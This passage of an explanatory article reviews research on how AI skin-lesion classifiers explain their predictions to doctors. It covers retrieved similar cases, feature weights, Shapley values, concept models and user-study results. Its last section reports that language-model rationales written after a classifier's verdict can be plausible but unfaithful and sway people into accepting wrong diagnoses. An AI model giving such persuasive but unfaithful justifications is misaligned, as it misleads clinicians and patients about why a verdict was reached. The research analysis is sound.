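| Past mole without ink | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 |

The doctor then compares pictures with pictures, without having to name everything they notice. The people who sort chicks by sex without knowing which cues they use could still judge whether two chicks look alike.

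Retrieved cases may also reveal that a classifier relied on an irrelevant feature. In the table, the mole with ink ranks above the mole without it only because of the violet. If every retrieved melanoma had ink beside it, an alert doctor might wonder whether the ink had produced the score. In an example from *AIDE* (2024), a classifier mistook a fish for a dog. The method picked out training images that had influenced the answer, some for it and some against it. All of them contained people, which suggested that the classifier associated people with dogs.

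If the same network produces the 80% score and selects the similar photographs, both come from the same patterns. A doctor who treats the photographs as independent support for the score therefore counts the same evidence twice.

### Percentages or a gallery of images?

The largest study comparing similar images with plain numbers as forms of support comes from dermatology. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Participants sorted photographs of skin marks into seven diagnoses, in batches of 28 with four photographs for each diagnosis. They judged each photograph without help before seeing one kind of support.

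Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when people saw a probability for each of the seven diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw a single probability that the mark was malignant, or when they saw similar images. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images and 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities. They enlarged fewer of the similar images as the test went on.

The gallery contained the four closest photographs from each of the seven diagnoses, 28 in all, on a website designed mainly for phones. Because every diagnosis had four photographs, people couldn't tell which diagnosis the network favoured by counting labels and had to compare small pictures instead. The percentages showed them the network's answer directly. The network alone identified 77.7% of marks correctly, averaged over the seven diagnoses, so people could have gained most of their 13 points by following it.

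A follow-up with 155 people supports this reading. When Tschandl and colleagues changed the percentages to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5% became a median loss of 6.3%, and experts were misled too. The network, a ResNet-34, is an early design that newer classifiers outperform, but people may still follow a ranked list as readily.

The result is therefore good evidence that a ranked list of diagnoses is more useful than an unranked gallery when people must choose among seven conditions. It doesn't show whether images add anything to percentages, because nobody saw both together. It also doesn't show that a probability alone is enough in the forearm example. The single malignancy score, which is the closest match to "80% melanoma", failed too, probably because it can't help anyone choose between two harmless conditions. The researchers suggest that it might work for a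 yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

### When the nearest cases amount to a vote

Gassner and colleagues had one experienced dermatologist and eight residents each diagnose 100 skin marks. A day later, they diagnosed the same marks, now rotated, with the six most similar photographs beside each one, whatever the diagnoses of those similar cases. Accuracy rose from 62% to 85%. The readers corrected 224 wrong diagnoses and abandoned only 20 right ones. The number of times they mistook another mark for a melanoma fell from 171 to 81, and the number of melanomas they missed fell from 21 to 14 out of 64.

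With this display, a reader could answer from the labels alone, choosing melanoma if five of the six cases were melanomas. A program that always gave the most common label among the six would have been right 89% of the time, and only two of the nine readers did better. Much of the improvement could have come from counting labels, which the readers in the larger study could not do.

The number of melanomas among the nearest cases also depends on the collection being searched. In the collection that Gassner and colleagues used, 67% of the photographs were moles and 11% were melanomas. Adding many more melanomas would put more of them among the nearest cases, even though the mark on the forearm would be the same.

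Pathologists show a similar pattern. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment*, had four pathologists read 50 tissue slides, then read them again at least a month later with the five most similar slides for each. Average accuracy rose from 51% to 81% for grading liver cancers and from 85% to 91% for finding breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. Confidence rose for every pathologist on both tasks, including one who got one fewer slide out of 25 right on the lymph node task.

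Neither experiment had a group that read the cases a second time without help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or memory. Radiologists have shown smaller gains. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system*, eight of them read 108 chest scans, half with a system that found similar scans and listed possible diagnoses. They read 31% faster with the system. They were also right more often, 42.2% of the time compared with 34.7% without it, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.083). *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* found a larger rise, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but had only three readers and 14 patients.

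### Matching one patch with another

Two photographs can look similar overall for an irrelevant reason. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a photograph of an ibex, a wild goat, that a program labelled "parachute" because the archive's parachute pictures also had clouds in a blue sky. To address this, the paper's program also compares parts of images. It finds the 50 closest photographs as before, divides each image into 49 patches, and matches patches in the new photograph with patches in each of the 50. It then ranks the 50 again by their five best-matching pairs of patches and gives the most common label among the top 20.

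The doctor sees up to five photographs with the matching patches outlined. In the forearm example, a box around the jagged edge might be matched to a box around the edge of a past melanoma. These matches explain the answer more faithfully than similar cases found after a separate classifier has decided, because the program uses the matches to choose its answer. However, the doctor still has to guess whether two patches matched in shape, colour or texture.

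The researchers tested two versions, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, which find the matching patches in different ways. The participants were lay people, 354 for photographs of everyday objects and 355 for photographs of birds from 200 species. Each participant saw 30 photographs with the program's answer and its confidence, and decided whether each answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What people saw besides the answer | Objects: correct | Birds: correct | Birds: right answers accepted | Birds: wrong answers rejected |
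|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81.6% | 65.5% | 90% | 41% |
| Similar whole images | 75.8% | 64.8% | 96% | 33% |
| Matched patches (EMD-Corr) | 78.9% | 67.6% | 85% | 50% |
| Matched patches (CHM-Corr) | 77.2% | 69.7% | 86% | 53% |

On everyday objects, people did best with no explanation, perhaps because they already knew what the objects looked like. On birds, they did best when they were shown matched patches. When people saw the same kind of pictures without the boxes marking the patches, accuracy fell to 64.1% for EMD-Corr and 65.7% for CHM-Corr, so the boxes seem to have helped.

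However, part of that advantage came from people being more doubtful in general. The group averages for birds give a d′ (a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones) of 1.35 with similar whole images, 1.17 with CHM-Corr, 1.05 with no explanation and 1.04 with EMD-Corr. People who saw whole images told right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the others, but were far too willing to accept answers. Those who saw patches rejected more answers, which helps when half of the answers are wrong. These comparisons are rough, because each group saw different photographs and most groups saw a different program's answers. All the programs used ResNet-50, another older network.

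### When every case has the predicted label

The whole-image display in that experiment contained only photographs from the category the program had chosen. Suppose the doctor sees "80% melanoma" and four past melanomas that look like the mark on the forearm. These photographs are weaker evidence than they seem, because the program searched its archive for the melanomas that looked most like the mark. With thousands to choose from, it could probably find four similar melanomas for many moles too. If, among the marks it labels "melanoma", it finds a convincing set for 95% of the melanomas and 80% of the moles, the set has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. The doctor would need to see whether the closest moles look even more like the mark.

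*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of contrast with 60 lay people and photographs of birds. Everyone saw the program's answer and five labelled photographs. For 33 people, all five were of the predicted species. The other 27 saw the closest photograph from each of the five species the program ranked most likely. Again, half of the program's answers were wrong.

| | Five cases from the predicted species | One case from each of five species |
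|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 22% | 49% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 80% |
| All judgments correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three quarters of the program's mistakes. Seeing contrasting species made people more suspicious of every answer, but also somewhat better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Their d′, again calculated from the averages, rose from 0.58 to 0.82.

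Whether this helps depends on how often the program is wrong. This one was right about 89% of the time on its full set of test photographs. If people accepted and rejected answers at the same rates on that full set, they would judge 83% correctly with one-sided cases and only 76% with contrasting ones. Contrasting cases would lead to more correct judgments only if the program was wrong more than about 29% of the time. But people might well become less suspicious after working with a better program, and extra doubt is more useful when the error could be a missed melanoma.

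Another remedy is to show typical members of the predicted category instead of those closest to the case being classified. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with 98 people who didn't know Kannada, a script used in southern India. Participants saw a handwritten digit, the program's answer and three examples, and rated from 1 to 5 how correct the answer was. They rated wrong answers 2.83 on average with the closest examples and 2.49 with typical ones. Ratings of right answers barely differed. Typical examples may make errors easier to spot because a misread digit can resemble a few odd specimens of the wrong number without looking like a normal one.

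No medical study has yet directly tested showing contrasting cases alongside a verdict. Tschandl and colleagues showed images from every diagnosis but withheld the network's ranking. Gassner and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in 2025, showed whichever cases were closest, so their readers saw a rival diagnosis only if one of those cases had it. For the forearm, the obvious test would show "80% melanoma" with the three closest melanomas and the three closest moles.

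### Examples chosen to teach

Similar cases are not always the most instructive ones. Bayesian Teaching chooses examples as a teacher would, by predicting what a learner will conclude from them. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, built a second model to stand in for the learner and gave it many possible sets of examples. The rule for choosing a set is:

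probability of choosing a set ∝ probability that the learner, after seeing it, gives the AI's answer

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If one set of four photographs gives the simulated learner a 90% chance of reaching the AI's answer and another gives it a 30% chance, the method is three times as likely to choose the first.

In the experiment, 631 people guessed which of two categories an image classifier would choose for each of about 150 photographs. Some saw two examples from each category, some saw heatmaps, some saw both and some saw neither. The classifier was wrong on two thirds of the photographs, far more often than in normal use.

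Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier's answers would match their own. They correctly predicted 85% of its right answers but only 33% of its wrong ones. With both well-chosen examples and heatmaps, they predicted 79% of the right answers and 44% of the wrong ones.

The heatmaps in the explanation helped people predict the classifier's mistakes, because people could see it responding to something odd, but made them worse at predicting its correct answers. The examples made no overall difference. Well-chosen examples were better than random ones when the classifier was right, especially for categories people didn't know well, but not reliably better when it was wrong. This is worrying for anyone hoping that examples will expose errors, although these examples came from both categories and the method had selected them to lead people to the classifier's answer.

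Yang and colleagues measured whether people could predict the classifier's answer, not whether they could classify the photograph themselves. The doctor already knows the program's answer is melanoma and needs to know whether it is right. Someone could become very good at predicting a program's answers without getting any better at recognising melanomas.

### Edited photographs

A program can also make a contrasting case, called a counterfactual image, by editing the photograph until the classifier's answer changes. Suppose the program smooths the jagged edge of the mark and the melanoma score falls from 80% to 40%. The doctor then knows that the shape of the edge mattered and roughly how much, which a heatmap can't show. If removing the ink had the same effect, the doctor would know to distrust the score.

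The smallest edit to an image that changes a classifier's answer is often useless to a person. The change may be too slight to see, as with the cat and dog that a network took for an airliner, so the editing program has to be limited to visible, realistic changes. People may also prefer larger edits. In a 2023 study by Delaney and colleagues, described by Ford and Keane, people who edited images to explain a classifier's mistakes often changed more than they needed to, and their edited images looked more like typical members of a category.

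An edited photograph also has no diagnosis, because no patient had the mark it shows and no laboratory examined it. It can show what would make the program answer "mole", but a real mole from the archive is better evidence of what moles look like, though weaker evidence of how the program works.

### Similar in what respect?

Two images can be alike in one way and different in another, and a single similarity score doesn't show which way is which. *A Vision–language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search method that lets the user name a body part, finding or disease and then finds scans that match in that respect. In one example, the user wanted scans with a swollen kidney and ureter. An ordinary search returned a plausible-looking scan that showed kidney cysts instead, while the directed search found a matching case. Across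 six groups of easily confused findings, the first scan retrieved by the directed search was the right kind more often than with the best ordinary search, by an average of 8.6 percentage points.

A doctor could use a search like this to find marks with a similar outline and see how many were melanomas. *Composed Vision-Language Retrieval for Skin Cancer Case Search* (2026) combines a photograph with clinical text, so the doctor might include the patient's remark that the mark had grown. The retrieved cases would already reflect that remark, so the doctor shouldn't count it again as separate evidence.

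Telling people which feature to check can help them even after the AI's explanation is gone. Tschandl and colleagues noticed from heatmaps that their network used the surrounding skin more when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. People tend to look only at the growth. The researchers taught 189 medical students to check the skin around it for sun damage, and the students then identified 47.3% of these growths, up from 32.5%.

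## Does it help to list the features the model counted for and against?

A doctor shown similar photographs still has to work out which features of a mark matter. A list can name those features and give each one a weight. For the mark on the forearm, it might list an asymmetrical shape and an irregular border as evidence for melanoma, and an even colour as evidence for a mole. The doctor can then check each item against the skin and see which ones they had already considered.

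Developers have three main ways to make such a list. Weight of evidence gives each feature a value based on its likelihood ratio. Shapley values divide a model's score among its inputs. Concept models predict named features, then use those to predict the category.

### A list the doctor can edit

A feature's weight of evidence is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, the factor by which it multiplies the odds:

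weight of evidence = ln(share of melanomas with the feature / share of moles with the feature)

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the weights in a list can be added together. A positive weight favours melanoma and a negative one favours a mole. If 20% of the marks the program assesses are melanomas, the odds of melanoma are 0.25.

| Item | Multiplies the odds by | Amount added to the log odds | Probability of melanoma so far |
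|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | −1.39 | 20% |
| Asymmetrical shape | 3 | +1.10 | 43% |
| Irregular border | 2 | +0.69 | 60% |
| Even colour | 0.5 | −0.69 | 43% |

The doctor looks at the border and sees that it is smooth. A hair may have lain across it in the photograph. Removing the border from the list halves the odds, from 0.75 to 0.375, and the probability falls from 43% to 27%.

The 27% doesn't account for the border, but a smooth border is evidence against melanoma. If 40% of melanomas and 20% of moles have irregular borders, then 60% of melanomas and 80% of moles have smooth ones. A smooth border therefore multiplies the odds of melanoma by 0.75, and the probability should fall to 22%.

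The list also helps the doctor avoid counting shared evidence twice. Suppose the doctor has reached an estimate of 50% from the asymmetry and the patient's report of growth, but hasn't yet examined the border or the colour. If the program's list is correct, the border and the colour cancel out, and the estimate should stay at 50%. A doctor who treated the whole assessment as new evidence would count the asymmetry twice, multiplying their odds by 3 and reaching 75%. The radiologists who saw bare probabilities seemed to make this mistake.

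Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues developed lists like this for complex classifiers in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021). Because people often neglect the starting point, the lists show it separately from the evidence. This also lets a clinic substitute its own starting point. If only 5% of the marks a clinic sees are melanomas, the three features in the table would give a 14% probability of melanoma.

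A test with 10 machine-learning practitioners suggests that lists of the features a model counted for and against a classification need careful presentation. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants used the lists to explain how a model had sorted news articles into categories. Seven struggled with the starting probabilities, though participants could still answer questions involving those probabilities. Two gave wrong answers after confusing a feature's negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The study didn't measure whether the lists improved anyone's decisions.

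### When the features overlap

The 43% is correct only if the features are independent given the true category. Within a category, asymmetrical marks may well have irregular borders more often than symmetrical ones do. Suppose that of 100 melanomas, 60 are asymmetrical, 40 have an irregular border and 36 have both. Of 100 moles, 20 are asymmetrical, 20 have an irregular border and 10 have both. Knowing only that a mark is asymmetrical still multiplies the odds of melanoma by 3, and knowing only that its border is irregular multiplies them by 2. Knowing both multiplies them by 36/10, or 3.6, not by 6.

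A conditional weight solves this by measuring what a feature adds to those already on the list. Among the asymmetrical marks, 36 of the 60 melanomas and 10 of the 20 moles have an irregular border, so once the list includes asymmetry, an irregular border multiplies the odds of melanoma by only 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. The table compares three lists for the same mark, assuming that colour is independent of the other two features.

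| How the program makes the list | Asymmetry | Irregular border | Even colour | Probability | After striking out the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature weighed separately | × 3 | × 2 | × 0.5 | 43% | 27% |
| Asymmetry first, then border | × 3 | × 1.2 | × 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| Border first, then asymmetry | × 1.8 | × 2 | × 0.5 | 31% | 18% |

The correct probability is 31% with the irregular border counted and 27% without it. The first list gives the wrong total. The third gives 31%, but striking out the border leaves 18% instead of 27%, because the asymmetry's factor of 1.8 is correct only when the border is irregular. To fix this, the program has to recalculate the remaining factors whenever the doctor removes an item, which here would return the asymmetry's factor to 3.

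Calculating conditional weights for many features takes a lot of data. When that is impractical, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest treating the features as independent, which brings back the original error. Developers can reduce this error by grouping features that tend to occur together. For example, a single item called "irregular shape" could multiply the odds by 3.6, but the doctor could no longer strike out the border alone.

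*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) describes a cruder safeguard. The program adds up weights for behaviours seen in videos of children but caps the total for social communication, so a long list of related signs can't raise the score indefinitely. It also counts each behaviour once, however often it appears. Users can change a weight and recalculate the score from the saved list without running the AI model again. The weights are provisional estimates based on published research.

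### Dividing a score among its inputs

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. SHAP, a widely used method for explaining models, applies them to the features behind a prediction. It starts from an average score, adds the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the score. Because the change depends on which features are already there, a feature's contribution is its average over every possible order:

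contribution = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

The three features in the first example can be added in six orders. The table shows what the irregular border contributes in each, assuming again that the features are independent given the category.

| When the border is added | Number of orders | Probability before | Probability after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
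| First | 2 | 20% | 33% | +13 |
| After asymmetry only | 1 | 43% | 60% | +17 |
| After colour only | 1 | 11% | 20% | +9 |
| Last | 2 | 27% | 43% | +16 |

The average is 14 percentage points. The same calculation gives +22 for asymmetry and −13 for even colour, and the three contributions together take the probability from 20% to 43%. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) explains that Shapley values are the only contributions that add up in this way and also meet two other basic conditions. The exact calculation uses every possible subset of the features. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so programs usually use a sample of them or a shortcut designed for a particular type of model.

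A doctor can't remove a feature's effect just by subtracting its Shapley value. Subtracting the border's 14 points from 43% leaves 29%, but the correct answer is 27%. The error is small here, but it arises even when the features are independent, because the 14 points are an average over many situations, some of them unlike the doctor's.

SHAP also needs a way to fill in absent features, since most classifiers can't run with an input missing. It can use values from other cases chosen at random. This shows how the model responds, but it may create unlikely combinations, such as a very lopsided mark with a perfectly smooth border. It can instead use only cases that share the known features, as in the table. These combinations are realistic, but the method may credit a feature the model never uses because it often accompanies one the model does use. Two SHAP lists for the same prediction can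 therefore differ even when both are calculated correctly.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in how they treat absent features. Its 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of cases from areas such as fraud and credit. Each explanation was a bar chart of each feature's contribution, with short written reasons based on the chart. None of the eight versions made people more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. The usual mathematical tests of an explanation's quality were also poor predictors of how clear people found it.

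Shapley values suit models that work from a table of named facts, such as a customer's income and past payments. A skin classifier's inputs are pixels, so its Shapley values would mark places in the photograph, much as a heatmap does. To list a feature such as "irregular border", the developer needs a program that recognises borders.

### Models that predict features first

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first estimates from the photograph whether each named feature is present. The second calculates the category from those estimates alone, usually with a weighted sum. If the doctor changes "irregular border" from present to absent, the second part recalculates the diagnosis. The result is the diagnosis the model would have given if it had detected no irregular border, but its accuracy still depends on the weights the model learned.

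The list doesn't explain how the first part recognised the border. If violet ink made the program report an irregular border, the doctor would see only the words "irregular border". But they could still check that part of the explanation by looking at the patient's arm, and would find that the border was smooth.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a software tool of the same name that combines concepts with weights of evidence. The user uploads a photograph of a skin mark and chooses one of seven diagnoses. The tool then shows how strongly each feature counts for or against that diagnosis, without recommending one. One version uses 12 named features, such as irregular pigmentation and a blue-white veil. Another finds its own unnamed features and illustrates each with five past photographs.

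Le and colleagues built the tool by replacing the last step of a concept model with a weight-of-evidence calculation. They tested it on 140 photographs using the F1 score, which falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms. The version with named features scored 73 to 79 out of 100, depending on the underlying network, compared with 77 to 80 for the original classifiers. The calculation treats the features as independent, so it can count overlapping signs twice. The researchers hadn't yet tested whether the tool helps users.

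The three methods differ in what they assume and in what their lists faithfully describe.

| Method | Main assumption | What the list describes |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A rule for filling in absent features | The classifier's behaviour under that rule |
| Concept model | The named features contain enough information to classify the case | How the model gets from features to category, but not how it detects the features |
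| Weight of evidence | Independent features, or known conditional weights | The classifier, if it calculates these likelihoods itself; otherwise a simpler stand-in |

Most image classifiers don't calculate how common a feature is among melanomas and among moles, so Alvarez-Melis and colleagues fit a second model to the classifier's answers and take the weights from that model. If the second model is a poor match, its list may look sensible but misrepresent how the classifier reached its answers.

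### Explanations modelled on dermatologists

The best evidence about feature lists for skin cancer comes from two studies of programs that explain their diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. For *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 14 dermatologists labelled 3,611 photographs with features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge, and outlined each one. A program trained on these labels diagnosed melanoma when it detected at least two features that indicate it. The program named and outlined each feature, and showed whether the evidence for that feature was strong or weak.

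In the study, 116 clinicians each diagnosed about 15 photographs of melanomas and moles three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked first alone, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles they identified correctly, rose from 66.2% alone to 72.3% with the diagnosis. It was 73.2% when they also had the explanation, a further increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

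The explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the program by about 18%, compared with seeing the diagnosis alone. They also agreed with the program slightly more often. When it was wrong, their agreement rose from 63% to 68%. That increase wasn't statistically significant, but an explanation that helped people catch errors should have lowered agreement in those cases.

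Clinicians may also disagree about which features a mark has. When two clinicians explained the same photograph, their lists of features had an average overlap of 0.28, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). A clinician's list overlapped with the program's about as much (0.27). So a doctor who strikes an item off the program's list might be correcting the program, or might just see the mark differently from the dermatologists who labelled the training photographs.

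The second study found a small gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists who each diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists' balanced accuracy was 79.9% when they saw only the program's diagnosis and 82.7% when they also saw its explanation. That is less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists. With the explanation, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

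Differences between the studies might explain why only the second found a reliable gain. In the 2025 study, the program was more accurate, the dermatologists didn't have to rate their confidence or trust, and the display showed only the explanation the program was most confident about. But everyone saw the same photographs twice, first without explanations and then with them at least two weeks later, so some of the gain may have come from practice. A comparison group that saw the diagnosis alone both times would have shown how much. The dermatologists also agreed with the program on 87% of diagnoses, up from 86%, so they may have gained partly by following it more often.

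Eye tracking showed that the dermatologists put more effort into cases where they disagreed with the program's diagnosis. With the explanation on screen, their eyes paused an average of 22.7 times in those cases and 16.7 times when they agreed. The difference was similar without the explanation, so disagreement seems to prompt a closer look with or without a list.

The 2025 program is more accurate than the earlier one, but its explanation is less faithful. The earlier program derived its diagnosis from the features it detected. The 2025 program produces the diagnosis and the list of features as separate outputs of the same network, so the diagnosis no longer depends on the list. This separation let the researchers also train it on photographs without feature labels. A doctor who rejected every feature listed in support of a melanoma diagnosis would have good reason to doubt the program,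 but couldn't work out what it would have diagnosed without those features.

### Do people need to correct the features?

Automatic tests suggest that correcting features can make a concept model much more accurate. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), a program added one feature typical of the correct category to the model's description of each image. Accuracy on the categories the model most often got wrong rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. But the program used the correct answer to choose each feature, and a person making a decision doesn't have that answer.

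*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people make the corrections. In one experiment, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using features such as time pressure. In the other, 342 people judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to, using features such as a striped chest. Each person judged 10 items, and the model was right about 8 of them.

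| What people saw | Emails: correct | Sparrows: correct |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the features | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and features they could correct | 83% | 83% |

Letting people correct the features made almost no difference on average, and neither display with features did reliably better overall than the model's answer alone. But when the model misclassified an email, people who saw the features without being able to change them were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

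About a third of the people who could correct features never did so. When they are left out, accuracy on the sparrows rises to 86%, which is just reliably better than seeing the answer alone (p = 0.049). This is the main evidence that correcting features helps, but it compares people who chose to make corrections with everyone in the other group, and those who chose to may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out the same kind of people made no difference in the email experiment. But being careful might help more with comparing two unfamiliar birds than with reading an email.

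People were better at spotting the model's mistakes when the features were easy to see. With sparrows, they changed 33% of the features the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right. With emails, where it is harder to judge whether a message creates "time pressure", they changed 22% and 9%. A smooth border on a patient's arm is probably easier to see, like a sparrow's striped chest, but the clinicians' differing lists show that people can disagree even about visible features.

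In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, 12 skin specialists used sliders to adjust features while diagnosing melanomas and harmless growths. Only 14 of their 93 changes altered the program's diagnosis. The changes generally left the list of features at least as accurate as before, but did not make the program's diagnoses more accurate. In another experiment in the paper, with 104 people playing blackjack, showing features improved people's choices, but those who adjusted the features did not do reliably better than those who didn't.

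The paper's explanation is that the models and the people using them gave the features different importance. A specialist might correct the border feature and expect a new diagnosis, even though the program had based its answer mainly on colour. The displays in these experiments showed which features the model had detected but not how much each one counted, so people could learn the weights only by changing features and seeing how the answer changed.

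## Do written explanations from language models inform or persuade?

A developer can also explain a classification in sentences. Under "80% melanoma", the screen might read, "The border is irregular, and one half of the mark does not match the other." Reading this takes no special training, and the doctor can check both features on the forearm. But a separate language model usually writes the sentence to fit the result the classifier has already produced.

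### How a language model writes the reasons

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, used this arrangement in experiments with more than a thousand participants. It works in four steps:

1. The classifier assesses the photograph and chooses a category.
2. Software sends the photograph and the name of the category to a language model that can process images.
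3. An instruction, called a prompt, asks the model to explain the reason for this diagnosis.
4. The model generates a short text, which the screen shows with the classifier's verdict.

The prompt instructed the model to give reasons based on the ABCDE rule, a melanoma checklist that covers asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution (change over time). The model was to list only criteria it was certain of. It received the verdict whether the verdict was right or wrong, and the prompt did not invite it to disagree.

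The language model received only the photograph and the label, so it had no record of what the classifier had responded to. If violet ink had produced the 80% score for the forearm, the model could still have described the border, because an irregular border is a standard reason for suspecting melanoma. The doctor might check the border, find it irregular, and never learn about the ink.

Text like this can also be true but one-sided. In the earlier example, a mark with an asymmetrical shape, an irregular border and an even colour has a 43% chance of being a melanoma if the features are independent. If the classifier answers "melanoma", the language model may mention only the shape and the border, which by themselves would give a 60% chance. If the classifier answers "mole", the model may mention only the even colour, which would give 11%. The text is strong evidence for a verdict only if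 the model could not easily have written something equally convincing for the other one.

Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely contained invented signs, but often cited criteria that were only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual-looking harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves. Language models may not depend much on the photograph. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models that process both images and text based their answers on familiar word patterns and made little use of the image.

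*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates three qualities that are easy to confuse in fluent text. A plausible explanation seems coherent and understandable to people, a faithful one reflects how the model actually reached its answer, and a useful one helps people do what they are trying to do. An explanation written after the answer can easily be plausible without being faithful. Asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Researchers still have to test whether the answer depended on that reasoning, and Sun's thesis examines how reliable such tests are.

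### Lay people follow the text in both directions

In the first experiment by Xu and colleagues, 623 lay people read a short introduction to melanoma and then each classified 12 photographs as melanoma or mole. The classifier was always right about 10 of the 12 and wrong about the other 2. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others saw a heatmap, three similar photographs with the predicted label, or written reasons.

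People were right 69.7% of the time without the AI and 75.8% with it, still below the classifier's 83.3%. Almost all the improvement came from harmless moles, where people's accuracy rose by about 11 percentage points. Their accuracy on melanomas barely changed.

The table shows how each display changed accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
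| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions. Because there were only two possible answers, this means people agreed with the AI more often both when it was right and when it was wrong.

The differences in these figures between written reasons and the prediction alone could be due to chance, both when the AI was right (p = 0.18) and when it was wrong (p = 0.11). The gap between those two situations was 11 points wider with written reasons, and that result is reliable (p = 0.03).

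If these effects stayed the same, written reasons would produce more correct answers than the prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A developer who looked only at total accuracy would choose to include written reasons for almost any decent classifier, even though they lead people to make more errors when the AI is wrong.

Three dermatologists also rated how correct and how informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, written reasons improved lay people's accuracy by roughly 10 points more than poor heatmaps or poorly chosen similar photographs did. This suggests that the advantage of written reasons did not come from their content. When the AI was wrong, written reasons also made people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy.

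Xu and colleagues suggest that text persuades because it takes little effort to follow. People have to interpret a heatmap or compare similar photographs, whereas a paragraph gives them a complete explanation. Reading "irregular border" may also make an ambiguous edge look irregular to them.

GPT-4V, an old model by 2026, wrote the texts through a March 2024 version of OpenAI's interface. A newer model might describe the photograph more accurately but also write more persuasively, and this experiment can't show which change would matter more. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may also have encouraged a confident tone. A newer model given the same prompt would still be justifying a verdict it didn't reach.

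### Did written reasons help or hurt physicians?

The second experiment involved 153 primary care physicians, who are closer to the family doctor examining the forearm. Their task was much harder. They saw 12 photographs of skin conditions such as eczema and Lyme disease, without patient history, and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. The classifier was right about 79% of the time on average.

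Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in 11.5% of cases. The AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points overall. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction and confidence alone, about 21 with similar photographs, 22 with heatmaps and 17.7 with written reasons.

*Nature Medicine* published the final version of the study in August 2026, and accounts of it seem to disagree about how AI assistance affected physicians. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone and that written reasons raised their accuracy least. The published abstract, listed by Stanford University, describes physicians as "resilient" and as benefiting whether or not the AI was accurate.

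These accounts make different comparisons. Physicians who saw the AI's diagnosis with written reasons did much better than they had without any AI. They gained 8 points less than physicians who saw the diagnosis alone, but that difference was not statistically significant in the preprint, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points worse to 4 points better. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that it was not significant in the published version either. So the study doesn't establish that the written reasons reduced physicians' accuracy, and it gives no sign that they improved it.

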